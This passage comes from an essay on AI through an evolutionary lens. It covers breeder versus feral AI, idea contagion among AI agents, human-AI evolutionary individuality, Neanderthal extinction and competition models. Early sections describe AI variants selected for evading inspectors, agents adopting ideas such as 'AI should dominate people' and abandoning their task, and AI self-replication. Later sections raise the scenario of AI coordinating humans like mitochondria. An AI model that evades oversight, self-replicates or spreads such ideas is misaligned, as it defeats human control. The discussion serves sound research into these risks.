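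But suppose the test wrongly rewards *f* = 0.5. The agents' scores will keep rising as they approach 0.5, while the 8% loss remains. Testing more variants only gets them to 0.5 sooner. Selection on real outcomes can correct the mistake, though perhaps slowly. So people could control every act of copying and still breed something they didn't want, if their tests measured the wrong thing.

### Evolution and the responsibility of engineers

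If people do the selecting, it may be misleading to call the process evolution. In *Engineering and Responsibility*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson objects to biological metaphors for engineered systems, because engineers have a different kind of responsibility for what they make than anyone has for evolution. She applies this even to AI's effects on human genes, arguing that people who knowingly change their own evolution are doing something closer to engineering.

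In *Darwin in the machine*, Selin Nugen studies how researchers use evolutionary language in three fields: evolutionary computing, which borrows variation and selection to solve problems; Artificial Life, which builds lifelike systems; and the study of existential risk. She is concerned that treating AI as a species under the same pressures as living organisms can make AI systems look like separate, autonomous beings, and she wants researchers to be clearer about where the analogy stops.

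Neither objection shows that selection is absent, and the figures in the table don't depend on what the process is called. But "deceptive AI evolved" describes events poorly if a company released a model that it knew had deceived its testers. Evolutionary language is most useful where no one chose the outcome, as when thousands of customers each pick the cheapest agent and together reward the least cautious developers. Even then, people made the individual choices and can change the rules that govern them.

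### The dispute over evolvable AI

In April 2026 Szathmáry, the biologist who helped draw up the list of major transitions, published a warning with Viktor Müller, who studies virus evolution, and Luc Steels, an AI researcher. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they think AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. The abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* suggests that such systems could change both what evolves and what it is made of. It calls for controls on replication and for selection pressures against deception.

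Müller, Steels and Szathmáry separate "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. This is close to the distinction between domesticated and feral AI, but they find it less reassuring. Farmers select cows for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait makes the cow or the maize harder to control. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, which is what lets humans control other species.

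Boudry replies that programmers have been selecting chess computers for ability for decades, and that the programs have become no harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board. An agent that can write software, send messages and spend money has many more ways to evade its owner's control, so the comparison is weak evidence that selecting such agents for ability would be safe.

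They also disagree about systems that anyone can copy and modify. The three scientists argue that even if the original firm selects for docility, later users may select for the ability to hold attention, evade filters or attack computers, which looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval farmers had no central plan either, and dogs became so varied because their owners wanted different things. He is right that this isn't blind selection, but it can still be dangerous if one of the breeders is a criminal who selects for evasion.

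Attempts to control AI systems can select for systems that evade control, just as an antibiotic that kills most of a bacterial population leaves behind the bacteria that can withstand it. In the earlier example, the variant declined when inspectors removed 15% of it each round. Suppose now that one system in 10,000 belongs to a version of the variant that is harder to recognise, and inspectors remove only 2% of that version each round. Each system of this version then leaves an average of 1.078 copies per round, and the version passes half of the population after 123 rounds, long after the recognisable version has almost vanished. For most of that time, the inspectors would seem to be succeeding.

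Boudry accepts this point and thinks feral AI is likely to appear one day, by accident or design. He expects an arms race like the one with computer viruses, which has lasted for decades without a real catastrophe. But he and Friederich had noted that most computer viruses have no source of variation, so this record is weak evidence about programs that could evolve.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, though they say this is not yet a result of evolution. Because the worst outcome would be the collapse of society, they want regulators to act before the danger is certain. Boudry also favours a ban on self-replicating agents in the wild, so the two sides disagree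 more about timing than about policy.

Neither side has measured how close AI is to evolving without supervision. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators will struggle to apply the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until someone defines it with measurable thresholds. They propose that risk assessments cover the whole system around a model, since a model that can't evolve alone might evolve once it has memory, tools and a way to make modified copies.

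### Ideas that spread between agents

Ideas can pass between agents without anyone copying a model. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this by putting six AI agents to work on a shared programming project. They gave one agent an idea and a drive to spread it, and later checked whether the others had adopted it. Some ideas were fairly harmless, such as a devotion to whales, and others were harmful, such as the belief that AI should dominate people. In one run, agents stopped programming to set up a whale conservation project.

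Harmless ideas generally spread more easily than harmful ones, which caught on in some models but not in others. More capable models tended to resist better, although the models also differed in other ways. Ideas rarely spread far when they had to pass through a single agent to reach the rest of the group. A brief warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune to them.

Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk real but currently limited. They had used a language model to vary the wording of the ideas over several generations, keeping the versions that spread best. The experiment shows that ideas can pass from agent to agent and that some wordings spread better than others. Because humans set the goal of the selection, it doesn't show that contagious ideas would arise and improve on their own. If they did, controlling how models are copied would not be enough to stop them,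 because the ideas would spread through the agents' ordinary messages.

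## Could humans and AI become one evolving individual?

AI might also evolve together with people as one unit. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have proposed that humans and AI could come to depend on each other so heavily that natural selection would act on the pair, in which case humanity would be absorbed into a new individual. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) describes the question as speculative, though potentially more profound than immediate worries about AI safety.

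### How a group becomes an individual

Biologists distinguish two ways separate living things become parts of a new individual. In a fraternal transition, relatives combine, as when the descendants of a single cell stay together and form a body. In an egalitarian transition, unrelated partners combine, as when two kinds of microbe merged to form the complex cell. People and AI systems aren't relatives, so they would need an egalitarian transition to become one individual.

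In fraternal transitions, it is hard to explain how bodies came to reproduce at all. Heredity is easier to explain, since the cells of a body are almost identical and a new body grown from one of them will resemble the old one. Heredity is the main difficulty in egalitarian transitions, because the partners already reproduce separately and nothing guarantees that a successful pairing in one generation will recur in the next. In the evolution of the complex cell, one microbe ended up inside the other, which solved this problem because the two then multiplied together.

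Selection can favor groups that reproduce only if some groups already do, so explaining the origin of group reproduction by its advantages is circular. Rainey avoids this circularity with the idea of ecological scaffolding, in which an outside condition or rule makes a group vary, reproduce and inherit as a unit before it can do so by itself.

His main example is a pond full of microbes. They use up the oxygen in the water, so they grow best at the surface, but they can stay there only by clinging to something. A few reeds stand in the pond, too far apart for microbes on one to touch those on the next. A single cell settles on each reed, and its descendants form a mat. Eventually the mat grows too heavy and sinks, and a cell from another mat colonises the empty reed.

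The mats now meet Lewontin's three conditions, although the cells have not evolved anything new. The mats differ because different cells founded them, they reproduce whenever one of their cells colonises a reed, and a new mat resembles the old one because it grew from one of the old mat's cells. Cells that multiply as fast as they can may form a mat that soon sinks, so cells that divide more slowly but make a glue that holds the mat together do better in the long run. Selection among mats therefore begins to change the cells.

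Rainey expects mats would eventually evolve their own way of reproducing, such as special dispersal cells, and would no longer need the reeds. Laboratory microbes have already evolved life cycles that alternate between mat-building cells and dispersing cells, so at least the early steps are realistic.

### The red and green bacteria

A scaffold can also hold unrelated partners together. In an experiment that Rainey reports, Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell tested this with two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, identical except that one glowed red and the other green. They put equal numbers of both into the central 60 wells of a plastic plate. A well with an even mixture looks yellow.

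Every 48 hours they chose 30 of the 60 communities to reproduce and discarded the rest. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each chosen community and put each sample into a fresh well, which gave them 60 communities again. In one version of the experiment they chose the 30 at random, and in the other they chose those closest to yellow.

After 35 rounds, every community in the random version was green, because the green cells grow faster. The communities chosen for their colour still contained both strains. Selection among communities had overcome the green cells' advantage within each community.

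It did so even though heredity was poor. A sample of 100 cells from an evenly mixed well will usually contain between 40 and 60 red ones by chance alone, and the green cells then have two days to outgrow them, so a yellow parent could easily have a greenish offspring. The experimenters made up for this by discarding half of the communities in every round.

Rainey predicts that the bacteria would eventually take over this work themselves. Suppose that at first only one in ten offspring communities closely resembles its parent. Then a red mutant appears whose interactions with green cells raise the figure to one in two. Its community will leave many more yellow descendants than the others, and these descendants will soon replace the rest. In mathematical models, communities evolve interactions that correct a bad starting mixture so well that the mixture stays heritable after the modeller removes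 the scaffold.

The experiment shows that an outside rule can keep two partners together, but the claim that they would later stay together without the rule rests on the models. Even in the final round, the experimenters were still supplying the wells, moving the cells and deciding which communities would reproduce.

### Families that inherit an AI

Rainey doubts that human societies could become individuals in this way. A government could assign people to groups, forbid them to marry outside their group or move, and split the groups that met some target to replace those that failed. But people would gain by breaking such costly rules, so he thinks the arrangement would last only as long as someone enforced it. If a society evolved a human equivalent of the queen bee, with everyone else working for her offspring, he thinks people today would find it horrific.

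A partnership between people and AI would need far less. Suppose a law requires everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy its contents to their child's device. A woman's assistant has learned over the years which foods make her ill, how she handles money and what sort of people she gets on with. Her daughter grows up with a copy, which keeps learning from the daughter and affects her health, career and choice of partner. If families with some kinds of assistant have more surviving children than others, those combinations of family and assistant will spread.

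The law plays the same role as the reeds. The devices can't reproduce by themselves, but people copy them whenever they have children. Parents already do something similar without a law when they pass on an old phone with their apps and subscriptions still on it. At first the AI would depend completely on the human, but the human could manage without it. Rainey expects selection on the pair to make the human dependent too.

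He also considers which parent's AI a child should receive. Mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's energy, come from one parent. If they came from both, the two sets could conflict inside the child, and harmful mutations could spread. He therefore thinks an AI inherited from one parent would be the more potent partner. He worries most that a state or a religious group could tamper with what parents pass on, for example by adding algorithms that steer children towards its own goals.

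One objection is that hammers also affect survival, and parents pass them on to their children. Rainey accepts that hammers and AI are alike in many ways, but replies that an AI learns from its user and responds at once, so a person and an AI can change each other much faster than a person and a hammer can.

He concluded in 2023 that such a transition was "imminently realizable". This is true in the sense that a parliament could pass the law tomorrow, but selection would then be slow. The bacteria went through 35 rounds in 70 days, while 35 human generations of 27 years each would take 945 years. Selection would also be much weaker, since no society discards half of its families in every generation.

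### What software updates do to heredity

An AI configuration that families pass on over centuries has to survive many software updates. The figures below are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose the company that makes the AI updates it four times a year, or 108 times in a 27-year generation. If each update erases a fraction *r* of what remains of the inherited configuration, the share left after *n* updates is (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

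| Lost at each update | Left after one generation | Left after two generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 81% |
| 1% | 34% | 11% |
| 10% | About 0.001% | Practically nothing |

A loss of 1% per update would weaken heredity without destroying it. Animal breeders predict how much a population will change in one generation with the formula R = *h*²S, where R is the change, S is how much the chosen parents differ from the average, and *h*² is the share of that difference that their offspring keep. Suppose the families who have the most children have assistants that score ten points above average on some trait. If the next generation keeps 34% of the difference, it will score 3.4 points above the old average. If it keeps 0.001%, it will score only about 0.0001 points above, so selection will have almost no effect.

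Recent learning is a partial exception, because what a parent's assistant learned last month would reach the child almost intact. But much of it would be gone by the time the child had children, so improvements could not build up over many generations, as they must for a complex adaptation to evolve. If the company sends everyone the same update, assistants also become more alike, which leaves less variation for selection to act on.

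The outcome depends on what an update replaces. If a company installed a new model but kept the user's stored notes and preferences, the loss might be close to zero. A consumer law that let families move those notes to another company's assistant would keep families from being tied to one firm. It would also strengthen heredity, and so bring Rainey's scenario a little closer without anyone intending it.

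Learning from other people also weakens heredity. Nejad Kourki cites the philosopher Kim Sterelny's argument that people seldom copy one person faithfully. They pick things up from relatives, neighbours and their own experience, so a cultural trait often has no clear parent. A teenager who inherited an AI assistant would probably replace many of its settings with those her friends used.

### Three routes to a composite individual

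In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey extends the argument from family devices to AI in general. He calls a transition "autogenic" when a lineage produces something new from within itself and then makes it part of what parents pass on to offspring. In experiments with simple groups of microbes, for example, mutant cells that arose within a group and exploited it could, under the right conditions, become its means of reproduction, starting new groups much as eggs and sperm start new bodies. The tumours of Tasmanian devils, by contrast, became independent of the animals that produced them.

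He describes three routes by which humans and AI might approach this:

1. **Persistent AI.** A large AI system lasts for generations without having offspring. Its makers retrain it, it keeps what it has learned, and it shapes how people communicate and make decisions.
2. **Replicating AI.** AI systems copy themselves, vary and evolve as lineages of their own, and then form partnerships with people.
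3. **Inherited AI.** AI becomes part of how children develop, and parents reliably pass it on. The family device is the simplest case.

Current language models fit the first route. This route is the furthest from producing a new individual because the combination of humans and AI has no offspring. Persistent AI could still act as a scaffold. In an extreme case, institutions might allow people to have children only if they used a particular AI system. Only the humans would reproduce, but no human lineage could continue without the AI.

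Partners on the second route could have conflicting interests, like any two species that live together. An AI lineage might spread faster by serving its users badly, and people would need ways to punish bad partners or switch to better ones. This route also requires AI to replicate freely, which Boudry and others want to ban. The third route needs a stable rule of inheritance, and so far parents pass on their apps to their children only by habit.

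The second and third routes could both lead to AI that descends alongside human families. Rainey doesn't claim that any of this will happen. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) explains that he aims to clarify how people could recognise such a transition, which they might miss because AI starts out as a tool.

### Companies that reproduce

Selection could work much faster on businesses than on families. Businesses vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily have offspring, because it is expensive to train a new staff and recreate the way an organisation works. Rainey suggests that AI could change this. An accounting firm, for example, might keep its procedures, training courses and most of its knowledge in a set of AI agents. To open in another city, it would copy the agents, rent an office and hire ten people for the agents to train. The new firm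 would resemble the old one and, if it did well, could produce others in the same way.

Rainey credits some of these ideas to Thore Schönfeldt of the University of Vienna. In a short preliminary paper, *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt argues that firms in which people and AI agents work like colleagues could meet the conditions for a transition even if nobody intended one. Firms that failed to earn enough could not replicate. Political or religious organisations might evolve similarly.

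In terms of selection, this is the most plausible of the scenarios. Software copies accurately, a firm can open a branch without waiting 27 years for a new human generation, and markets already close down many of the firms that do badly. But a new branch recruits strangers instead of inheriting people from its parent firm, and those recruits can resign and have children outside the firm. These firms would therefore fail West and colleagues' first test for a transition, which is that the parts can no longer reproduce outside the whole.

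The evolving unit would be the firm's software and procedures, and human labour would be one of the resources that firms compete for. Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep people who comply with the AI's routines. If so, employees would lose power long before they were absorbed into a single evolving individual. The difference between employing people and absorbing them could shrink if every employer worked this way, because people who can resign from any one firm may still be unable to earn a living without working for another.

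Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reads Rainey and Hochberg as suggesting that competition between cultures could turn into faster competition between combinations of culture and AI. Such selection would be weak, because cultures, like societies, rarely reproduce.

### Comparison with bodies and beehives

Past transitions left marks that biologists can look for in humans and AI. In *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality* (2023), the biologist Daniel McShea looks for these marks in human societies. He doesn't deny outright that societies have become individuals, but he thinks they look very unlike the cases biologists accept. His four reasons concern societies without AI, and some apply to people and AI better than others.

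He first argues that societies have no clear boundaries. An individual must be a distinct thing, with stronger connections inside it than to the outside. The molecules in a drawer, for example, are bound more tightly to each other than to the rest of the dresser. People, by contrast, belong to a family, a tennis club, a workplace and a nation at the same time, and the memberships of these groups only partly overlap. A person and an AI assistant don't form a clearly bounded unit either, because the person may use one system at work, another at home and a third at the doctor's, while each system serves thousands of other people.

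McShea's next reason is that societies rarely reproduce, and Nejad Kourki builds his case on the same point. This is a strong objection to the idea that a nation or culture could be an evolving individual. It is a weaker objection to Rainey's families, who would have children and copy their devices, and it barely applies to firms that copy themselves.

McShea also finds that people don't commit to their roles as the parts of a true individual do. A liver cell never turns into a nerve cell, but a firefighter can become a pianist. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* places the main threshold in such transitions at the point where some members irreversibly commit their bodies to helping others. People who rely on AI have not passed a point like that, because they can relearn what they have stopped doing.

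The last of the four is that the parts of an individual tend to get simpler. A free-living cell has to feed, move, defend itself and reproduce, while a skin cell mainly has to hold on to its neighbours, so it has fewer internal structures. Mitochondria lost most of their genes, and the workers of some insect species have no ovaries. Human brains may have shrunk over the past few thousand years, but McShea thinks this is inconclusive. He also notes that people can physically survive alone in the wild, which none of their cells can do. He would count lost behaviour as well as lost body parts, so if people permanently lost the ability to find their way, remember appointments or judge an argument without AI, that would be evidence for the theory.

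McShea admits that his judgements are impressionistic and that someone should collect data. Yohay Carmel has collected some and takes a different view. In *Human societal development* (2023), he compares societies over the past 12,000 years on three measures that rose in earlier transitions.

- **Size.** The largest society grew from hundreds of people to more than a billion, a number that China passed in 1982.
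- **Specialisation.** Hunter-gatherers had perhaps two to four distinct roles. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists 5,412 occupations.
- **Inseparability.** Members of a society become inseparable from it when neither individuals nor small groups can survive and raise children in isolation from it. Carmel thinks this has been nearly complete since the first cities arose in Mesopotamia almost 6,000 years ago, because no small group has had all the skills it would need.

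He hypothesises from these trends that human society is becoming an individual. He concedes that it lacks the specialisation that came first in bodies and insect colonies, where some members reproduce and others don't. Nejad Kourki replies that people can depend on one another completely without their society having offspring. That seems right, so inseparability alone can't settle whether society is becoming an individual.

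Inseparability is still the most useful of Carmel's measures for AI. AI systems still depend on people, but people can do without AI, and most living adults grew up before chatbots existed. Even if people came to need AI, they wouldn't necessarily need their own particular system, just as they need food but can change grocers. A family and its AI would share one fate only if the family depended on the particular system it passes on, and anything that makes switching systems easier weakens that dependence.

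### A shared body or a shared mind

The evolutionary theory doesn't require humans and AI to become a single mind, though talk of "merging" often suggests one. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) distinguishes an evolutionary individual, which is a unit that selection acts on, from a cognitive individual, which is a system that keeps and revises its own picture of the world and uses it to remember, plan and judge. Many biological collectives are units of selection without being minds. A person might also think more and more closely with an AI while selection continued to act only on people.

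Shi sorts the relations between people and AI into five levels:

| Level | What marks it | Where things stand |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental use | Taking the AI away leaves the person's habits of thought unchanged | Current tools |
| Cognitive scaffolding | The AI reliably helps a person think, but the person sets the goals and judges the results | Common |
| Recurrent functional coupling | After repeated use, each partner's next step regularly depends on the other's | Emerging |
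| Partial informational integration | Shared records make what the pair does next depend on their history | Possible with some AI agents |
| Constitutive cognitive integration | Person and AI maintain and revise the same memories together, and use them in many kinds of thinking | Not established |

Heavy use doesn't move anyone up to the last level. A driver who would be lost without satellite navigation is still using an outside aid. For the strongest kind of integration, Shi would want influence in both directions. For example, a man might tell his assistant that a family quarrel happened before the wedding, not after, and the assistant would correct its record. Months later, the record would change how he remembered the wedding, and therefore how he planned the next family party. He would also have to remain able to reject what the assistant had stored.

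These requirements are testable, which is an advantage over most talk of merging, but the last is partly a value judgment. Shi wants the human to keep authorship and control, and so builds this into the definition of the strongest integration. A system that rewrote a person's memories without letting them object might be just as integrated in practice, though worse for that person.

The middle levels have their own risks. A mistake in an assistant's record can affect what its user later looks up, decides and believes about himself, even though the two are far from sharing a mind. People may also wrongly treat the assistant as a mere tool or a full partner.

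### What would happen to the human part

Rainey's warning about the outcome comes from the history of the complex cell, which formed from a bacterium and an archaeon, a member of a group of single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria. In Rainey's account, only the archaeon ended up in control. It gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the cell's genes and regulates the rest. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its own genes.

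Rainey thinks that having made AI would not protect humans. Selection on a composite favours whatever arrangement leaves the most offspring, regardless of which part came first. If AI were better at coordinating the whole, it could end up in a role like that of the nucleus, with humans in a role like that of the mitochondria. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a possible future in which humans provide reproduction and energy while AI serves as the informational hub. The Santa Fe Institute reports that Rainey and Hochberg think humans could become parts of an entity that AI coordinates.

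Coexistence with AI requires humans to remain a distinct kind that directs its own affairs. A future in which humans became like mitochondria would not meet that requirement, though it could reassure someone concerned only with extinction. Mitochondria are in nearly every animal and plant cell and have lasted far longer than most species, but they no longer live as a distinct kind or direct their own affairs.

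Hochberg is less worried and calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because in many transitions the parts lost their autonomy but the result was a more complex and stable form of life. This describes the wholes well, but it leaves largely open whether the change was good for the parts. That question hardly arises for a bacterium, but it does for people. If Shi is right that a unit of selection need not share a mind, the people inside a human–AI individual would still have their own thoughts and wishes, and might well notice their loss of autonomy.

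The comparison shows that the founding partner can end up subordinate, but not how likely this is, because it is a single case and people and AI would start from different positions. In Rainey's family scenario, people decide when to reproduce, and the AI is copied only when they do. AI would have to take over much of that decision before humans resembled mitochondria. Rainey thinks future devices might come to determine for themselves how information passes between generations. AI systems already influence whom people meet as partners, as he and Hochberg point out, but that gives them far less control over reproduction than deciding who has children would.

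Societies can become more complex without taking freedom from their members. Carmel predicts that as societies become more integrated, individuals will receive more care but also be controlled more. In response, Nejad Kourki cites examples from the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow. Some of the earliest cities, in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, were large and complex without the same degree of control from above. Unlike bacteria, people had some choice about how to organise themselves.

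People would also have the most choice early on. When the experimenters chose communities at random, the green bacteria took over and the partnership ended. A later parliament could likewise repeal a law that made families pass on their AI. Repeal would come too late if people had by then lost the ability to earn a living, find a partner or bring up children without the AI. Researchers could measure now, and again every few years, whether people who give up AI can still do these things.

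## Does living beside a more capable competitor lead to extinction?

If people and AI stay separate and live side by side, there are precedents for both survival and extinction. New forms of complexity have arisen many times, and most of the older ones are still here, which some writers find reassuring. But the Neanderthals died out, and many animals lost their habitat to people who meant them no harm. Ecologists have a theory of when two competitors can both persist, which helps explain why both outcomes occur.

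### The argument from older forms of life

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, ranks everything from stars to laptops by the energy that flows through each gram per second. Stars and galaxies score at most about 100 ergs, plants and animals between 1,000 and 100,000, present-day society about 500,000, and military jets about 100 million. Some machines therefore already rank above their makers, though he stresses that the measure tracks complexity and not intelligence. He thinks humans and machines could coexist. In his view, earlier transitions led to coexistence rather than dominance, as when galaxies gave rise to stars, life began on a hostile planet, and plants and animals adapted to each other.

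John Smart (2026), president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, makes a similar argument about living things. He writes that life has added one network on top of another, from self-copying chemistry to complex cells, bodies, brains, culture and now AI. He says the older networks "don't disappear as the new ones emerge", but form new power relationships with them.

Microbes are the best evidence for this view. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimate that bacteria contain about 70 billion tonnes of carbon and all animals together about 2 billion. Even if the figure for bacteria is ten times too high, which they think possible, bacteria would still outweigh animals.

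But bacteria are an enormous group, while humans are a single species. Smart says that life's networks are immortal but species are not. If AI wiped out humans and left other mammals alone, his network of brains would survive. Chaisson also writes that evolution has few winners and mostly losers, and he lists loss of control to machines among the ways humanity might go extinct. The record they cite covers broad categories, and it doesn't show how often a single species survives the arrival of a more capable one.

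Several of the examples also involve no competition. Galaxies are made largely of stars, and animals need plants. Bacteria mostly live where animals don't, since about 90% of their mass is deep underground, in aquifers and beneath the sea floor. These cases suggest that an older form is likely to last when the newcomer needs it or lives somewhere else. Neither condition is certain to hold between humans and AI.

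### What happened to the Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading across Europe. In *We Are the Neanderthals*, Pinheiro (2026) suggests that people may now be in the Neanderthals' position, with AI as the newcomer. The value of this comparison depends on why the Neanderthals disappeared. Researchers still dispute the cause, and more than one explanation may be right. In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) sort the explanations into four groups: small and fragile populations, a changing environment, competition with modern humans, and interbreeding.

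A recent set of simulations strongly supports competition as an explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction. Marco Vidal-Cordasco and his colleagues modelled Europe between 55,000 and 27,000 years ago, using past climates and animal populations to estimate how many people each region could feed. According to Infobae's *Cómo el Homo sapiens habría sellado el destino de los neandertales* (2026), Neanderthals survived in 98% of the runs in which modern humans stayed few, even when the climate changed severely. Their risk of extinction rose sharply when modern humans multiplied and spread. Even without better tools or fighting, modern humans could displace Neanderthals by eating the same food and settling land that Neanderthals had left in cold periods, which kept them from returning when it grew warmer.

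Isolation made extinction more likely. A Russian report on the study, *Вымирание неандертальцев*, says that when birth rates were low, Neanderthals died out in 16% of runs if their bands moved around a lot and in 98.2% if the bands were cut off from one another. The anthropologist Ariane Burke and her team also found that the parts of Europe best suited to Neanderthals were less well connected than those best suited to modern humans, as ScienceAlert reports.

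An older simulation by Oren Kolodny and a colleague gave neither species any advantage, and Neanderthals usually vanished within 12,000 years simply because modern humans kept arriving. But Archaeology's *New Thoughts on the Extinction of Neanderthals* (2017) explains that one species had to die out in every run, because the model did not allow two species to share a niche. The simulation therefore shows which species would die out and how soon, but not whether extinction was inevitable.

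Neanderthals may already have been vulnerable to extinction. Joshua Akey's team at Princeton estimated that there were only about 2,400 breeding individuals, according to UNIAN's *Neanderthals Did Not Go Extinct Because of the Climate*. Krist Vaesen and his colleagues found in simulations that inbreeding, small numbers and bad luck could have wiped them out without modern humans, as The Scientist's *Homo sapiens Might Not Be Responsible for Neanderthal Demise* reports.

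The DNA evidence is mixed on whether inbreeding explains the Neanderthals' extinction. One 2026 study found that Europe's late Neanderthals all descended from a single surviving group, and that their genetic diversity was lowest about 42,000 years ago, shortly before they died out (Live Science, *Major disruption in Neanderthal history*). Another study that year examined 27 Neanderthals from Belgium and France and found that they belonged to a large population of connected groups, and that many showed little sign of inbreeding (Live Science, *Some of the last surviving Neanderthals were remarkably diverse*). Inbreeding therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least in that region.

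Interbreeding could have made the Neanderthals disappear without anyone dying early. In the model by Amadei and colleagues, small groups of modern humans repeatedly join Neanderthal bands and have children with them. Neither species has any advantage, but there are so many more modern humans that Neanderthal ancestry is almost completely diluted after 10,000 to 30,000 years. This probably didn't happen in Belgium and France. Neanderthals there may have overlapped with modern humans for up to 500 generations, yet Nature Asia reports that researchers found no modern human DNA in them.

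The best explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction is that several causes worked together and that the spread of modern humans was an important one. If so, their extinction is a warning about numbers and territory more than about intelligence, since a modest advantage in either numbers or territory could have been enough. But it is a weak basis for predicting what AI will do, because there were only a few thousand Neanderthals and there are more than 8 billion people, and because Neanderthals had no say in how many modern humans there would be.

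### Animals that were in the way

The Xerces blue was a butterfly that lived on the sand dunes of San Francisco. It died out in the early 1940s, after builders who meant it no harm had covered most of the dunes with houses.

People have done this on a much larger scale by farming. Livestock production takes up over a quarter of the world's land surface, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*, which names changes in land use as a leading cause of the global decline in biodiversity. *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships* reports that pasture covers 70% of the deforested area in the Amazon. Ranchers clear forest to sell beef, and the animals that lived there die as a side effect.

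The decline of large animals began long before ranching. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* reconstructs the population histories of 139 large species from their DNA and finds that 91% declined. The total mass of such animals fell by an estimated 92–95% over the past 50,000 years, in a pattern that fits the spread of modern humans better than it fits changes in climate. Hunters killed many of these animals on purpose, but they probably did not intend to eliminate them from whole continents.

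Animals that people find useful have had a different fate. Bar-On and colleagues measure each group by the carbon in its bodies:

| Group | Billions of tonnes of carbon |
|---|---|
| Livestock, mainly cattle and pigs | 0.1 |
| Humans | 0.06 |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 |
| Domestic poultry | 0.005 |
| Wild birds | 0.002 |

Livestock outweigh all wild mammals by about fourteen to one, and by numbers alone, cattle are among the most successful large animals that have ever lived. Their wild ancestor, the aurochs, has been extinct since 1627. Cattle survived and multiplied because they were useful to people, but people decide where they live, which of them breed and when they die. A similar future for humans, which is roughly what Butler predicted, would not count as coexistence, however many people there were.

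Counting surviving species can also miss a large decline within a group. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that the mass of wild marine mammals has fallen by about 70% since the 1850s, while only about 2% of their species have gone extinct.

### When two competitors can both persist

In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in the same tubes on the same food, and one species always displaced the other. When he replaced the winner with a third species that fed mainly at the bottom of the tube, both survived. Ecologists generalised such results into the principle of competitive exclusion: two species limited in the same way by the same resource can't both persist. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* applies the principle to Neanderthals and modern humans, and adds the condition that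 the environment be uniform.

Few competitors are limited in exactly the same way, so the useful question is how much overlap they can tolerate. The standard way to answer it is with the Lotka–Volterra competition equations, named after the mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. For humans and AI they are

dH/dt = r_H·H·(1 − (H + a·A)/K_H)

dA/dt = r_A·A·(1 − (A + b·H)/K_A)

The symbols have these meanings:

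- *H* and *A* are the amounts of humans and AI, and dH/dt and dA/dt are how fast those amounts change.
- *r_H* and *r_A* are the rates at which each would grow if resources were plentiful.
- *K_H* and *K_A* are their capacities, meaning the amount of each that the environment could support if the other were absent.
- *a* is the human capacity that one unit of AI uses up.
- *b* is the AI capacity that one unit of humans uses up.

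The human population stops growing when *H* + *a·A* reaches *K_H*, at which point people and AI together have used all the room for people. AI likewise stops growing when *A* + *b·H* reaches *K_A*.

Both persist in a stable balance if each species limits itself more than it limits the other. One more unit of AI slows AI's own growth in proportion to 1/*K_A*, and slows human growth in proportion to *a*/*K_H*. The first number has to be larger, which means that *a* must be less than *K_H*/*K_A*. By the same reasoning *b* must be less than *K_A*/*K_H*. If both conditions hold, either species can recover from low numbers even when the other is at full capacity. They then settle at

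H = (K_H − a·K_A)/(1 − a·b) and A = (K_A − b·K_H)/(1 − a·b).

Suppose the human capacity is 10, which could stand for ten billion people, the AI capacity is 1,000, and *b* is 1. Humans can persist only if *a* is below 10/1,000, or 0.01. If *a* is 0.005, each unit of AI uses up 0.005 units of human capacity, and the populations settle at about 5 for humans and 995 for AI. If *a* is 0.02, a full population of AI would use up 20 units of human capacity when only 10 exist, so humans die out.

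These numbers are invented, but they show that AI can be a hundred times more abundant than humans could ever be without driving them out. What decides the outcome is the overlap in resources. The overlap that humans can tolerate shrinks as AI's capacity grows, however, so an arrangement that was once safe can stop being so:

| AI capacity | Humans persist if *a* is below | Human level if *a* stays at 0.005 |
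|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 5.0 |
| 1,500 | 0.0067 | 2.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0 |

In this model, greater capability would matter mainly by raising AI's capacity, for example by letting AI build and run itself on energy it couldn't use before. Greater efficiency is less of a threat. If engineers halve the energy each unit of AI needs, twice as many units can run on the same supply, but each takes half as much from humans, so the total loss to humans is the same.

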